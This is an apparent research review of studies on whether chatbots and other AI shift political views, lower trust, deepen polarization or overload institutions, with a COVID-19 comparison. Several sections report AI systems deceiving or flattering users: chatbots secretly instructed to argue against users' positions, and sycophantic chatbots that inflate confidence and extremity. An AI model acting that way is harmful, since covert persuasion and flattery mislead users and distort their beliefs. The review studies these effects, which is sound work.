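In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came much closer to ordinary use. They built their own chatbot app, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 people from three US states used it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, part of the group had a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others had the ordinary version. At the end, some of them also had one conversation in which a chatbot openly challenged their view.

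The single open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion. It moved opinion by half a point on a five-point scale (0.36 standard deviations), while the hidden campaign moved it by a twentieth of a point (0.034 standard deviations). If the question had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by about 1, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size.

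Part of the explanation is that four in ten people in that group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news to the app to create more openings for it. Velez and colleagues adjusted for this by dividing the effect by the extra share of people who received the intended argument, which was 51 percentage points. That gives 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations for people who received the hidden argument, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is also much weaker than a sustained argument. People in the group were somewhat more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers.

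This is the best evidence so far that a company could not easily use its chatbot to secretly change public opinion. It is reassuring about the hidden bias that Forethought worries about, at least when the bias concerns one policy and comes from an added instruction. The researchers did not test a model retrained to favour one side, which might argue more skilfully. Their participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material.

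Users who raise a political subject themselves start the kind of conversation that had the large effect, but few conversations are about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.5 percent of Americans' conversations with Claude, and politics, public policy and social issues together came up in almost 6 percent. A dramatic AI incident could raise that share for a few days, while officials were deciding what to do.

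Participants in these experiments also usually hear only one side, from one persuader. In a real dispute over the halted run, the company, its critics and several governments would all argue at once, and people would hear from friends and newspapers too. If each side had an equally good chatbot, much of the effect might cancel out. Costello and colleagues' study gives some support to this, since a second, corrective conversation undid the effect of the first. However, the people most exposed to one side's chatbot may not hear the reply, and a company that supplies everyone's chatbot can decide which positions the chatbot will argue for.

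Warnings seem to help as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), Orchinik and Rand found that a chatbot had less influence on participants who saw a short general warning before it tried to change their minds. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar benefit from telling people that a chatbot has instructions to persuade them. Both protections require someone who knows about the attempt and is willing to disclose it.

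### Chatbots that agree with their users

Sycophantic chatbots can distort people's beliefs by reinforcing the views they already hold. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four models. After a brief conversation with a chatbot that agreed with them, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them. A chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased, but saw the challenging one as highly biased. Users who try to choose a fair chatbot may therefore choose one that shares their opinions.

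Comparing a flattering chatbot with an argumentative one can exaggerate the harm of flattery, because part of the difference comes from the effects of arguing. For this reason, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses as its main comparison a neutral chatbot that presents several perspectives without taking sides.

Agreement can make people surer without making them better informed, and the reason is statistical. Suppose a man is trying to find a hidden rule for sequences of three numbers, and guesses that it is "even numbers that go up by two". He asks a chatbot for examples that follow the rule, and it offers 8, 10, 12. If the examples were a random sample, they would be useful evidence. Perhaps only one in four would fit his guess if the real rule were broader, while all would fit if he were right. Each fitting example would then multiply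 the odds in his favour by four. After three, even odds would become 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4), and he would be about 98 percent sure.

But if the chatbot chooses examples because they fit his guess, he will see fitting examples whether he is right or wrong. Even though every example is genuine, they give him no evidence about whether he is right. He becomes almost certain when he should still consider the odds even.

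*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover the rule behind a number puzzle. An ordinary GPT model, with no instruction to flatter, hindered discovery and raised confidence about as much as a version told to confirm people's guesses. When people instead received examples drawn at random from the true rule, they discovered it about five times as often. Number puzzles are very different from politics, but an official who suspected that an alarming safety test was faulty could be misled in the same way. If he asked a chatbot what was wrong with the test, it could list several real flaws, but it could do the same for almost any test, including one that had correctly identified a dangerous model.

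Agreeable chatbots may also make people less willing to compromise. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two studies with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who used the flattering version were less willing to repair the relationship. A quarrel with a friend may be a poor guide to disputes between political opponents, however. These studies also mostly measure people minutes after a conversation. A test of sycophancy as long as Velez and colleagues' test of persuasion might find that the effect builds up over months, or that people get bored with praise.

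### Handing over the work

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people to test what happens when people get AI help and then lose it. In the first, some participants worked on twelve fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and others worked on them alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57 percent of these, compared with 74 percent for people who had worked alone. The AI users also skipped more problems (20 percent compared with 11 percent), although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

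This first result probably overstates the effect. The researchers excluded people who could not solve at least three of the practice problems, but a weak student with GPT-5 could pass that test by copying its answers. The AI group may therefore have kept more people who were bad at fractions. Liu and colleagues fixed this flaw in a second experiment by testing everyone beforehand without AI. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71 percent compared with 77), and the difference in how often people gave up was too small to be statistically reliable. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, showed the same general pattern.

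How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 percent, about the same as people who had worked alone. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested from the start. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment among high school students with a similar result. Practising with GPT-4 left the students worse at mathematics when they had no help, but a version that worked more like a tutor did less harm.

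A simple explanation for most of the gap is that one group had practised fractions and the other had not. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to have impaired anyone's ability to think. Lost practice would still matter if it extended to the skills people need as citizens, such as reading a long document or noticing a weak argument, but the experiments do not show that it will.

People may also be bad at noticing the change in themselves. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them 24 percent faster. Afterwards they thought they had been about 20 percent faster, but they had been 19 percent slower. Newer tools may well speed up such work, but the trial is a reason not to rely on users' own reports of how AI affects their thinking.

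*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) uses "belief offloading" for cases in which a person adopts a belief because of what an AI system produced, acts on it, and keeps holding it. A legislator might ask a chatbot to summarise the case for halting the training run, repeat its conclusion in a speech, and then defend it for years as her own view. If the conclusion is wrong, she may never get a clear sign of it, whereas someone who copies a wrong answer about fractions can find out from the next page. The idea is plausible, but the paper offers a definition and examples rather than an experiment.

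### Views about AI policy

No published experiment appears to test whether chatbots change people's views about pausing AI development, licensing models or signing treaties. The closest is *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), which had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, or chat about travel. Of the 65 proposals, 34 were about AI chatbots, such as how human-like they should be and which sources they should use. The researchers asked the chatbots to discuss the proposals but did not tell them to persuade anyone.

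About 44 percent of the people who discussed the AI proposals said the conversation had changed their views. To judge whether the changes were for the better, Hewitt and colleagues compared them with the results of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues in small groups, and organisers measure opinions before and after. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. People who had chatted about travel showed no such pattern.

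The deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the chatbot conversations left it about the same. This is a problem for Matthews's idea of chatbots as a converging technology, even though the six models had very similar effects, as he would expect. Unlike Burn-Murdoch's simulated users, the real users in Hewitt and colleagues' study did not move towards the centre.

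These proposals were also fairly mild. A company loses little if the public wants its chatbot to sound less human, but it could lose billions of dollars if the public supports a halt to its next model. Velez and colleagues came closer to testing a company's interests, because they chose basic income partly for its association with AI developers, who have promoted it as a response to unemployment caused by AI. Their results suggest that a company would gain little by inserting such a policy into unrelated chats, and much more by arguing for it when users asked. Nobody has yet measured how much a chatbot can change the views of people who ask it whether the government should restrict its developer.

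## Whether AI has lowered trust, deepened polarization or overloaded institutions

Experiments show that a chatbot can change a person's beliefs in a few minutes, but not whether AI has already left whole countries more distrustful, divided or overloaded than they would otherwise be. Changes on that scale have many possible causes, and timing can rule some out. Few people had used anything like ChatGPT before OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, so chatbots cannot have caused a decline that was over by then.

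### Trust was already low

Pollsters have asked Americans since 1958 whether they trust the government in Washington to do what is right. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) collects the answers for the Pew Research Center. In 1964, 77 percent said they trusted it always or most of the time. That share fell through the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal to about a quarter in 1980. It recovered in the mid-1980s and again after the attacks of September 2001, then sank during the Iraq War and the financial crisis. Since 2007 it has stayed at about 30 percent or below.

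Two Gallup measures of public trust have fallen since the 1970s. The first measures trust in newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S* puts it at 68 to 72 percent in the 1970s, and Gallup's *Media Confidence in U.S. Matches 2016 Record Low* puts it at 34 percent in 2022. The second measures average confidence in institutions such as Congress, public schools and big business. It was 48 percent in 1979, according to the Miami Herald, and Saad's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (2026) puts it at 27 percent in both 2022 and 2026. Average confidence in the nine institutions included in 1979 was 28 percent in 2025.

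| What Americans trust | Early figure | Last figure before ChatGPT | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 77% (1964) | 20% (May 2022) | 17% (September 2025) |
| News media | 68–72% (1970s) | 34% (2022) | 33% (2026) |
| Major institutions, on average | 48% (1979) | 27% (2022) | 27% (2026) |

Nearly all of the decline in trust in the federal government came before ChatGPT. Trust fell by 60 points in total, to 17 percent, and 57 of those points were lost by May 2022. The remaining three-point drop is smaller than the ordinary movement between polls. For example, trust rose from 17 percent in March 2019 to 27 percent a year later.

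Recent changes in Americans' trust in the federal government have followed party politics more closely than technology. Between May 2024 and September 2025, as Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president, the share of Democrats who trusted the government fell from 35 to 9 percent, while the share of Republicans who did rose from 11 to 26 percent. Supporters of both parties could use the same chatbots, so chatbots do not readily explain why trust moved in opposite directions. There was a similar partisan gap long before these chatbots, in February 2006, when 53 percent of Republicans and 20 percent of Democrats trusted the government under George W. Bush.

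Trust in the news media rose during a year in which AI spread quickly. Fischer (2026) reported in *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* that it went from a record low of 28 percent in 2025 to 33 percent in September 2026. Republicans' trust rose from 8 to 22 percent, while Democrats' barely changed.

Other recent figures are worse. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, October 2026) reported record lows in Gallup's measures of trust in the federal government and in each of its three branches. *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters* (Scribner, 2026) reported that 51 percent trusted the American people's judgment on democratic matters, down from 54 percent in 2024. This kind of trust should fall if people believe that deepfakes easily fool everyone else. But a three-point drop is within the usual margin of error for a national poll, and the figure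 has been below 60 percent since 2018.

Science has kept more public confidence than most institutions. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 61 percent of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in it, and only small business and the military scored higher. If scientists independent of the developer confirmed an alarming test result for a new AI model, more people might believe them than would believe Congress or the press.

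A flat trend does not prove that AI has had no effect, since AI might have lowered trust while something else raised it. Trust this low also has little room to fall. And these polls are all American, so they don't show what has happened in countries where trust was high when chatbots arrived. Still, Americans' low trust in their institutions is a decades-old problem that AI has coincided with and, at most, made slightly worse.

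### Calling real evidence fake

The polls could also miss narrower damage, because they measure trust in institutions rather than trust in evidence. Someone might trust newspapers as much as they did in 2022 but be much quicker to dismiss a genuine recording.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, tested whether politicians gain by calling true reports fake. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal in which a politician had made an offensive remark. Some then saw a response the researchers had written for the politician, while a comparison group saw none. In one version, the politician claimed that nobody can know what is true any more. In another, the politician blamed opponents and urged supporters to stand firm.

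Both versions worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations with the first and 0.21 with the second (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread). In one experiment, 44 percent of the comparison group said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of people shown a false denial. In another, the share who believed the politician had made the remark fell from 44 percent to about 35 percent. The denials even won over some supporters of the other party.

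In three of four tests, calling a genuine video a deepfake had no detectable effect on support for the politician. The exception was a test in November 2022, just after the midterm elections, in which the politician blamed opponents for the video and gained support. By then, only 8 percent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 22 percent in February 2021. Schiff and colleagues could not tell whether the result was due to this growing awareness, the recent election or a difference between the two groups of participants.

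These experiments show that the liar's dividend exists, but not that AI created it. A politician can claim that a journalist invented a story without mentioning AI, and this lie worked best against text. Calling the report fake won more support than silence or an apology, and at least as much as a plain denial. If it works only slightly better than a plain denial, Simon and Altay are right that AI adds little to ordinary lying.

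But the result for video may be out of date. Participants believed the videos at a time when few of them could have made a convincing fake, which is no longer true. If the experiment were run now, after an election in which a party committee made a fake of James Talarico speaking, more people might accept a false denial. A leaked recording of managers discussing a failed safety test would then be weaker evidence than it would have been in 2021. AI could plausibly have increased the liar's dividend, but showing this would require repeating the video tests with current audiences.

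People's trust in video can also hurt innocent people. Schiff and colleagues point out that if denying a real video does little, denying a fake one may do little too. If a forged video showed an engineer confessing that the test was rigged, the engineer could find it hard to persuade anyone that the confession never happened.

The false denials did not lower trust in the media, but each participant saw only one or two of them, and no more than a third of people in the comparison groups trusted the media to begin with. Years of hearing politicians call true reports fake could still lower trust.

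### Where readers turn when they can't tell what is real

Simon and Altay expect people who worry about fakes to rely more on sources they already know. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) tested this with readers of *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers, nearly all of them subscribers, took one of two short quizzes. One showed three pairs of pictures and asked which of them AI had generated. It was meant to show readers how hard this is, and on average they got 28 percent of the answers right. The other quiz asked which countries a set of real pictures came from, and readers got 88 percent right.

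Readers who had tried to spot the AI pictures became more concerned about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations. Their trust in each news source, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself, fell by about 0.05 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 3, trust in the newspaper dropped by only about 0.02 points from an average of 2.9.

Yet readers who had taken the AI version of the quiz used the newspaper more. Campante and colleagues linked about 6,000 of the readers to records of their activity on its website. In the three days after the quiz, the AI group visited 2.5 percent more often than the others. The difference shrank over the next few weeks until it was no longer detectable. After five months, about 3 percent of the AI group had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4 percent of the others.

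Trust in a newspaper can fall while its value to readers rises. Suppose a reader thinks 95 of every 100 stories in her newspaper are accurate, but only 70 of every 100 on social media are. After the quiz, she lowers her estimates to 94 and 60. She now trusts both less, but the newspaper's advantage has grown from 25 stories to 34, so she has more reason to pay for it. These numbers are invented, but Campante and colleagues explain their result the same way. In their account, AI makes every source less reliable, and good outlets can limit the damage because they check what they publish.

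This is good evidence for Simon and Altay's prediction, at least among people who already have a source they trust. But subscribers to a serious newspaper are an unusual group, and even among them, only frequent readers visited more, while occasional readers hardly changed their habits. In the United States, where 22 percent of Republicans and 50 percent of Democrats trust the news media, many people who became worried about fakes would have no newspaper they trust. They might turn to a politician or an influencer, or stop following the news.

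The experiment also gives the clearest evidence that awareness of AI fakes can lower trust in news, but the drop was tiny and doesn't seem to have lasted. In a follow-up survey of 1,683 people in February 2026, Campante and colleagues found no effect on concern or trust. One quiz is much weaker exposure than years of seeing fakes every day, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect that is renewed each time a fake fools someone.

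News outlets have a commercial reason to provide such reminders. Campante and colleagues estimate that the subscribers the quiz helped keep would be worth about €456,000 a year to *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. If Simon and Altay are right that warnings about AI themselves cause some of the damage, outlets may profit from giving them.

### Algorithms that rank and models that write

People often blame "AI" for political hostility without saying which kind they mean. A ranking algorithm chooses which posts appear in a social media feed and in what order, usually by predicting what will hold a user's attention. Social media companies were using such algorithms long before ChatGPT. Generative AI writes posts or answers questions about them. An experiment on ranking therefore provides little evidence about how chatbots affect society.

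Hostility between Americans of different parties was growing before either technology was common. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2022), the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared twelve wealthy countries over four decades. Affective polarization grew most in the United States, but it fell in six of the twelve. The internet reached all of them, so technology alone can't explain the difference.

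The effect of feed ranking depends on what an experiment changes. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users to feeds showing the newest posts first, for three months around the 2020 US election. People spent much less time on the platforms, but their views on issues and feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

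A later experiment, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025), changed how much hostility 1,256 users of X saw during the 2024 presidential campaign. For ten days, a language model picked out posts that expressed hatred of the other party or contempt for democracy, and software moved those posts up or down in each person's feed. Participants then rated the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised their ratings by a little more than 2 points, and seeing more lowered them by a similar amount.

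The two results are compatible because putting the newest posts first does not remove the angry ones, and users in the 2020 experiment saw more political content than before. Together, the experiments show that ranking can slightly change hostility when it changes how many hostile posts people see. It is less certain that the platforms' own algorithms have made countries more hostile, because turning them off for three months made no detectable difference. The ten-day experiment was also too short to show whether its 2-point effect would grow over years or level off.

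Generative AI played a part in both outcomes, because Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to do the sorting. A platform could use the same kind of model to calm its users, or to keep them angry if anger kept them on the site.

Platforms have also begun to place AI-written text inside discussions. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, ran two experiments on simulated social media sites, where some participants saw an AI summary of the conversation. The summaries improved the quality of people's comments and did not systematically make them more toxic or negative. But people who saw a summary participated less, and their comments resembled the summary more closely.

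Suppose there is a long online argument about the halted training run, and an AI summary describes the halt as a choice between public safety and jobs. People who read the summary first may write more careful comments about those two issues, and the argument may become calmer. But if the summary leaves out the important question of whether the government had the right to order the halt, fewer of them may ask it. This would be a small case of the narrowing that Yang and colleagues fear.

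The evidence on whether generative AI has deepened polarization is thin and mixed. In experiments, sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme, while ordinary conversations about policy barely changed the gap between the parties. Comments on a simulated site are also an imperfect measure of how people feel about their political opponents. American polarization has risen during the period of generative AI, but that doesn't show AI caused the rise, and much of it came earlier. AI could plausibly increase or reduce polarization in the future.

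### Cheap to write, costly to check

Lahlou (2025), in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*, argues that overload connects AI's present harms with its future dangers. In this account, overwhelmed institutions govern AI badly, and the AI then strains them further. The paper contains no new data, so it does not establish whether AI has overloaded any institution.

AI could overload institutions by making documents much faster to write. Until recently, writing a letter, legal complaint or scientific paper usually took longer than reading one, which limited how many institutions received. AI can now write any of these in minutes, but someone still has to check whether the claims in them are true.

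A moderate increase in mail can also suddenly overload an office that was coping well, even if every letter is honest. To use invented numbers, suppose a legislator's staff can read 500 letters a day and 450 arrive. If AI leads people to send a third more, 600 arrive each day and 100 of them go unread. After twenty working days, the office has 2,000 unread letters.

The staff could also use a language model to sort 600 letters by subject quickly and draft the replies. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* describes experiments in which Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch compared standard replies to constituents with AI-assisted ones, and concludes that the more personal AI-assisted replies raised trust. But an office that answers every letter this way may still not know what its voters think. Checking whether a letter came from a real voter, or whether its claim about a safety test is true,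 takes longer than sorting it.

Kreps and Kriner (2023) argue in *How AI Threatens Democracy* that AI also makes letters to legislators less informative by making them easy to write. Legislators have long treated a letter as a sign that somebody cares about an issue, because it took effort to write. Without that effort, a thousand different letters against halting a training run could come from a thousand worried voters or from one lobbyist. A legislator who can't tell which may ignore all such letters, including the sincere ones.

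### Letters to legislators

Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes a 2020 experiment in which Kreps and Kriner tested whether legislators' offices would treat machine-written letters differently. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control, taxes and policing. The researchers used these letters to train GPT-3, an early language model, and had it write more. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators.

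The legislators replied to 17.3 percent of the human letters and 15.4 percent of the machine-written ones, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. The reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health policy, but somewhat lower for the machine-written letters on taxes, policing and reproductive rights. GPT-3 made some odd mistakes. In one letter, "Rebecca Johnson" described herself as a single father, which at least one legislator noticed.

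The experiment shows that even a weak early model could write letters that legislators' offices answered almost as readily as human-written ones. Current models would be unlikely to make mistakes such as describing Rebecca Johnson as a father. But a reply doesn't prove that the staff took the writer for a real person, or show that any legislator changed a vote. The experiment also didn't test overload, since each legislator received only four or five emails. It shows that someone could send a flood of letters without the wording revealing that AI wrote them, but not that anyone has done so.

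Software that detects AI writing would help less than its accuracy suggests. Kreps and Kriner report that such tools can be right almost 90 percent of the time. Suppose an office receives 1,000 letters, of which AI wrote 100, and uses a tool that judges 90 percent of each kind correctly. The tool flags 90 of the AI-written letters and 90 of the 900 that people wrote, so half of the flagged letters are from people. Even with a perfect tool, staff could not assume that a flagged letter was insincere, because many sincere voters use a chatbot to help them write.

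Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators should rely more on opinion polls and town meetings. Both are harder to fake, but polls cost money and town meetings reach only people who have time to attend.

### Floods without AI

Mass-produced comments could flood public comment systems before language models could write a plausible letter. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its plan to change net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. About 70 percent came from two sources. Brookings reports that one organised campaign against net neutrality produced more than 8 million comments, and a college student who supported net neutrality produced another 7 million with a simple script.

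Officials could see what had happened because the senders had copied so much. Only 6 percent of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38 percent of all those the commission received. A language model could have written 15 million comments, each worded differently.

The 2017 flood shows that institutions can be overloaded without AI, so a rise in the number of comments doesn't prove that AI caused it. AI could, however, make it harder for officials to recognise a fake campaign. It is a plausible cause of future trouble, and the letters experiment makes it more plausible, but neither the experiment nor the 2017 flood shows that AI has already left a public body unable to do its work.

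### A conference doubles in size

The strongest case that AI has caused overload comes from computer science. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in its area, and researchers build careers on papers accepted there. In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 edition, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for the two previous editions.

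Each of those papers needs experts to decide whether its proofs are right and whether they matter. At three reviews per paper, the conference would need almost 5,000 reviews, compared with 2,400 for 800 papers, but the number of people able to write them has not doubled.

In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the conference's program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. It adopted experimental rules in response:

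- Nobody may submit more than five papers.
- Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, so a careless paper can damage a reputation even if the conference rejects it.
- Each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

The first three rules restore some of the effort that AI removed. A model can write a proof overnight, but a person who doesn't understand the proof will find it hard to explain on camera. The fourth rule lets the reviewers use AI to keep up. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a similar proposal from a group of theory professors, who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

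AI is probably a cause of the increase in submissions to STOC. The jump is large and sudden, it came when models had become good at this kind of mathematics, and the organizers say that AI has made the papers easier to write. But there is no similar conference without AI to compare it with. Some of the extra papers may be good, since AI has solved real problems in the field, but reviewers are just as busy either way.

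The new rules did not prevent submissions from doubling, but they may still make the increase manageable. It will take at least one edition to find out. The committee has responded quickly, which is some evidence that extra load does not inevitably overwhelm institutions.

Governments would find it harder to copy these rules. A conference can turn away anyone who won't make a video, but a legislature can't do that to voters or limit them to five letters each. Any rule that makes it harder to send a comment also keeps out people with little time or money, while a company with a large legal department would barely notice. STOC's organisers also had months to prepare for a deadline they had set themselves. Officials deciding whether to halt a training run might have to deal with the letters, leaks and technical reports in the week they arrived.

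## What the COVID-19 pandemic shows about trust, polarization and decisions in a crisis

Lower trust and deeper polarization caused by today's AI would matter for later decisions only if distrustful and divided societies make worse decisions than others. The COVID-19 pandemic is the best recent test of whether they do, because nearly every government faced the same new danger within a few months, while populations differed widely in how much they trusted the authorities and one another.

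Distrust could harm a country's response by making people less likely to follow their leaders' decisions, which is a problem of compliance, or by making leaders less likely to decide well, which is a problem of choice. If nobody obeys a sensible mask rule, the problem is compliance, but if the government spends six weeks arguing over whether masks work, the problem is choice, even if citizens would obey any rule it made. If officials halted an AI training run after an alarming safety test, compliance would depend on the company and on the public's willingness to accept the drawbacks, while a good choice would depend on whether the officials had understood the test.

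Researchers have studied whether people complied with pandemic policies far more than how governments chose them, partly because compliance is easier to measure. Phone data show how many people stayed at home, and clinics count vaccinations, but there is no similar record of how well a cabinet reasoned. An early review, *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic*, identified 12 papers and sorted the research into five areas. Only one area covered whether trust affected which policies governments adopted and when. The others were compliance, deaths, perceived risk, and the pandemic's effect on trust.

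### Trust and infections in 177 countries

The most widely discussed study, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), covers 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. It first adjusted each country's infection rate for conditions that no government could quickly change, such as altitude, population density and the season. It then compared the adjusted rates with 28 other factors, one at a time.

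Three of these factors were trust in other people, trust in government and trust in science. The measure of trust in other people was the share of respondents to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, who said that most people can be trusted. The measure of trust in government was an index that combined answers from that survey and Gallup's world poll. Countries with more trust in other people or in government had fewer infections. Official scores of how well countries had prepared for a pandemic had no meaningful relation to infections or to the share of infected people who died.

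Bollyky and colleagues calculated how infections might have changed if every country had at least as much trust as Denmark, which scores higher than about three quarters of countries. If trust caused the differences in infections between countries, Danish levels of trust in government would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13 percent (uncertainty range 6 to 18), and Danish levels of trust in other people by about 40 percent (24 to 51).

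Neither trust in government nor trust in other people was clearly related to the infection-fatality ratio, the share of infected people who died. Fewer infections would still mean fewer deaths. A country of 10 million people with the study's average infection rate (433 per 1,000 people) and average fatality ratio (3.4 per 1,000 infections) would have about 4.3 million infections and 14,700 deaths. A 13 percent cut in infections would prevent about 1,900 of those deaths, and a 40 percent cut about 5,900.

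Vaccination could explain part of the pattern. Among richer countries, where vaccines were widely available, vaccination rates were higher in those with more trust in government or in other people. But countries with more trust also had fewer infections in 2020, before there were any vaccines, and Bollyky and colleagues could not find out why. People reduced their movement more in less corrupt countries, but not clearly more in countries with more trust.

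The 40 percent figure is a poor guide to what would happen if trust alone changed. People trust each other less in countries with more inequality and corruption. Because the study tested each factor separately, it cannot show which of them mattered. The infection totals are model estimates. Bollyky and colleagues could not explain most of the variation between countries, and they say their study was not designed to identify causes.

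Other comparisons also link trust to better results but differ on which kind matters. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, compared 35 mostly rich countries. Before any adjustment for other factors, each additional 10 percentage points of trust in government went with about 75 fewer deaths per million people by mid-November 2020, and the same increase in trust in other people went with about 45 fewer. Existing levels of trust mattered less as the pandemic went on. Casey also describes a study of 107 countries in which trust in science had the strongest link to fewer deaths, while high trust in other people went with more deaths. Bollyky and colleagues had found no significant link for trust in science and a large benefit from trust in other people.

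Comparing regions within a country can remove some of the differences that confuse comparisons between countries, because the regions share a national government. Charron and colleagues, in *Why does COVID‐19 kill more in some places than in others?*, studied up to 165 regions in 20 European countries. They compared deaths in the first 27 weeks of 2020 with the average for the same weeks of the previous five years. Within Spain, deaths were about 60 percent above that average in Madrid and 2 percent below it in the Balearic Islands. Regions with less trust in other people and in political institutions tended to have more excess deaths.

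Charron and colleagues also measured how far trust was divided along party lines. For example, two regions could both average 5 out of 10 for trust in parliament. In one, everyone gives a score of 5. In the other, the government's supporters give 8 and its opponents give 2, so half the population may refuse to follow the rules. In some of the study's analyses, regions with wider gaps between supporters and opponents had more excess deaths. Chance also played a large part in the first wave, because the virus reached some cities and ski resorts weeks before others.

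### American states

The United States had the best preparedness score of 195 countries before the pandemic and some of the highest death rates during it. By July 2022, Vermont had reported 111 deaths per 100,000 people, about the same as Denmark, while Mississippi had reported 551, slightly more than Russia. Bollyky, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs*, tried to explain the differences between states.

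Adjusted for age and existing illness, the death rate was about 13 percent lower in a state where 50 percent of people trusted others than in one where 40 percent did. Poverty was more strongly related to deaths than trust was. The study also included trust in the federal government, but the links it reports are for trust in other people and, for infections only, trust in scientists. That is a reason to be cautious about the worry over AI, since much of it concerns trust in institutions.

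The party of a state's governor had no clear relation to its infections or deaths, but more people died in states where a larger share of voters chose Donald Trump in 2020. Governors decide whether to issue rules and residents decide whether to follow them, so this pattern suggests that residents' behaviour mattered more than which party was in charge. However, governors of the same party made very different decisions, so party is only a crude measure of what a governor decided.

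Polarization may also have kept some states from getting the full benefit of their health systems. More doctors and higher health spending per person were associated with higher vaccination rates in states that voted for Joe Biden, but not in states that voted for Donald Trump. Clinics and vaccines help little if many residents avoid them because of their politics.

### Republicans and Democrats under the same rules

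A state with many Republican voters may also be poorer, older or more rural, so state averages cannot show whether Republicans themselves were more likely to die. Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, examined this more directly by matching 538,159 deaths in Ohio and Florida between 2018 and 2021 to individual voters. They used data from before the pandemic to estimate how many people in each party, county and age group would normally have died, then calculated how far actual deaths exceeded that number.

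| Deaths above the expected number | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to March 2021 | 19.4% | 18.8% |
| April to December 2021, when all adults could get vaccinated | 25.8% | 18.1% |

In the first period, Republicans and Democrats had almost the same excess death rate. In the second, after adjustment for age and state, the Republicans' rate was 7.7 percentage points, or 43 percent, higher than the Democrats'. The gap was largest in counties where few people were vaccinated.

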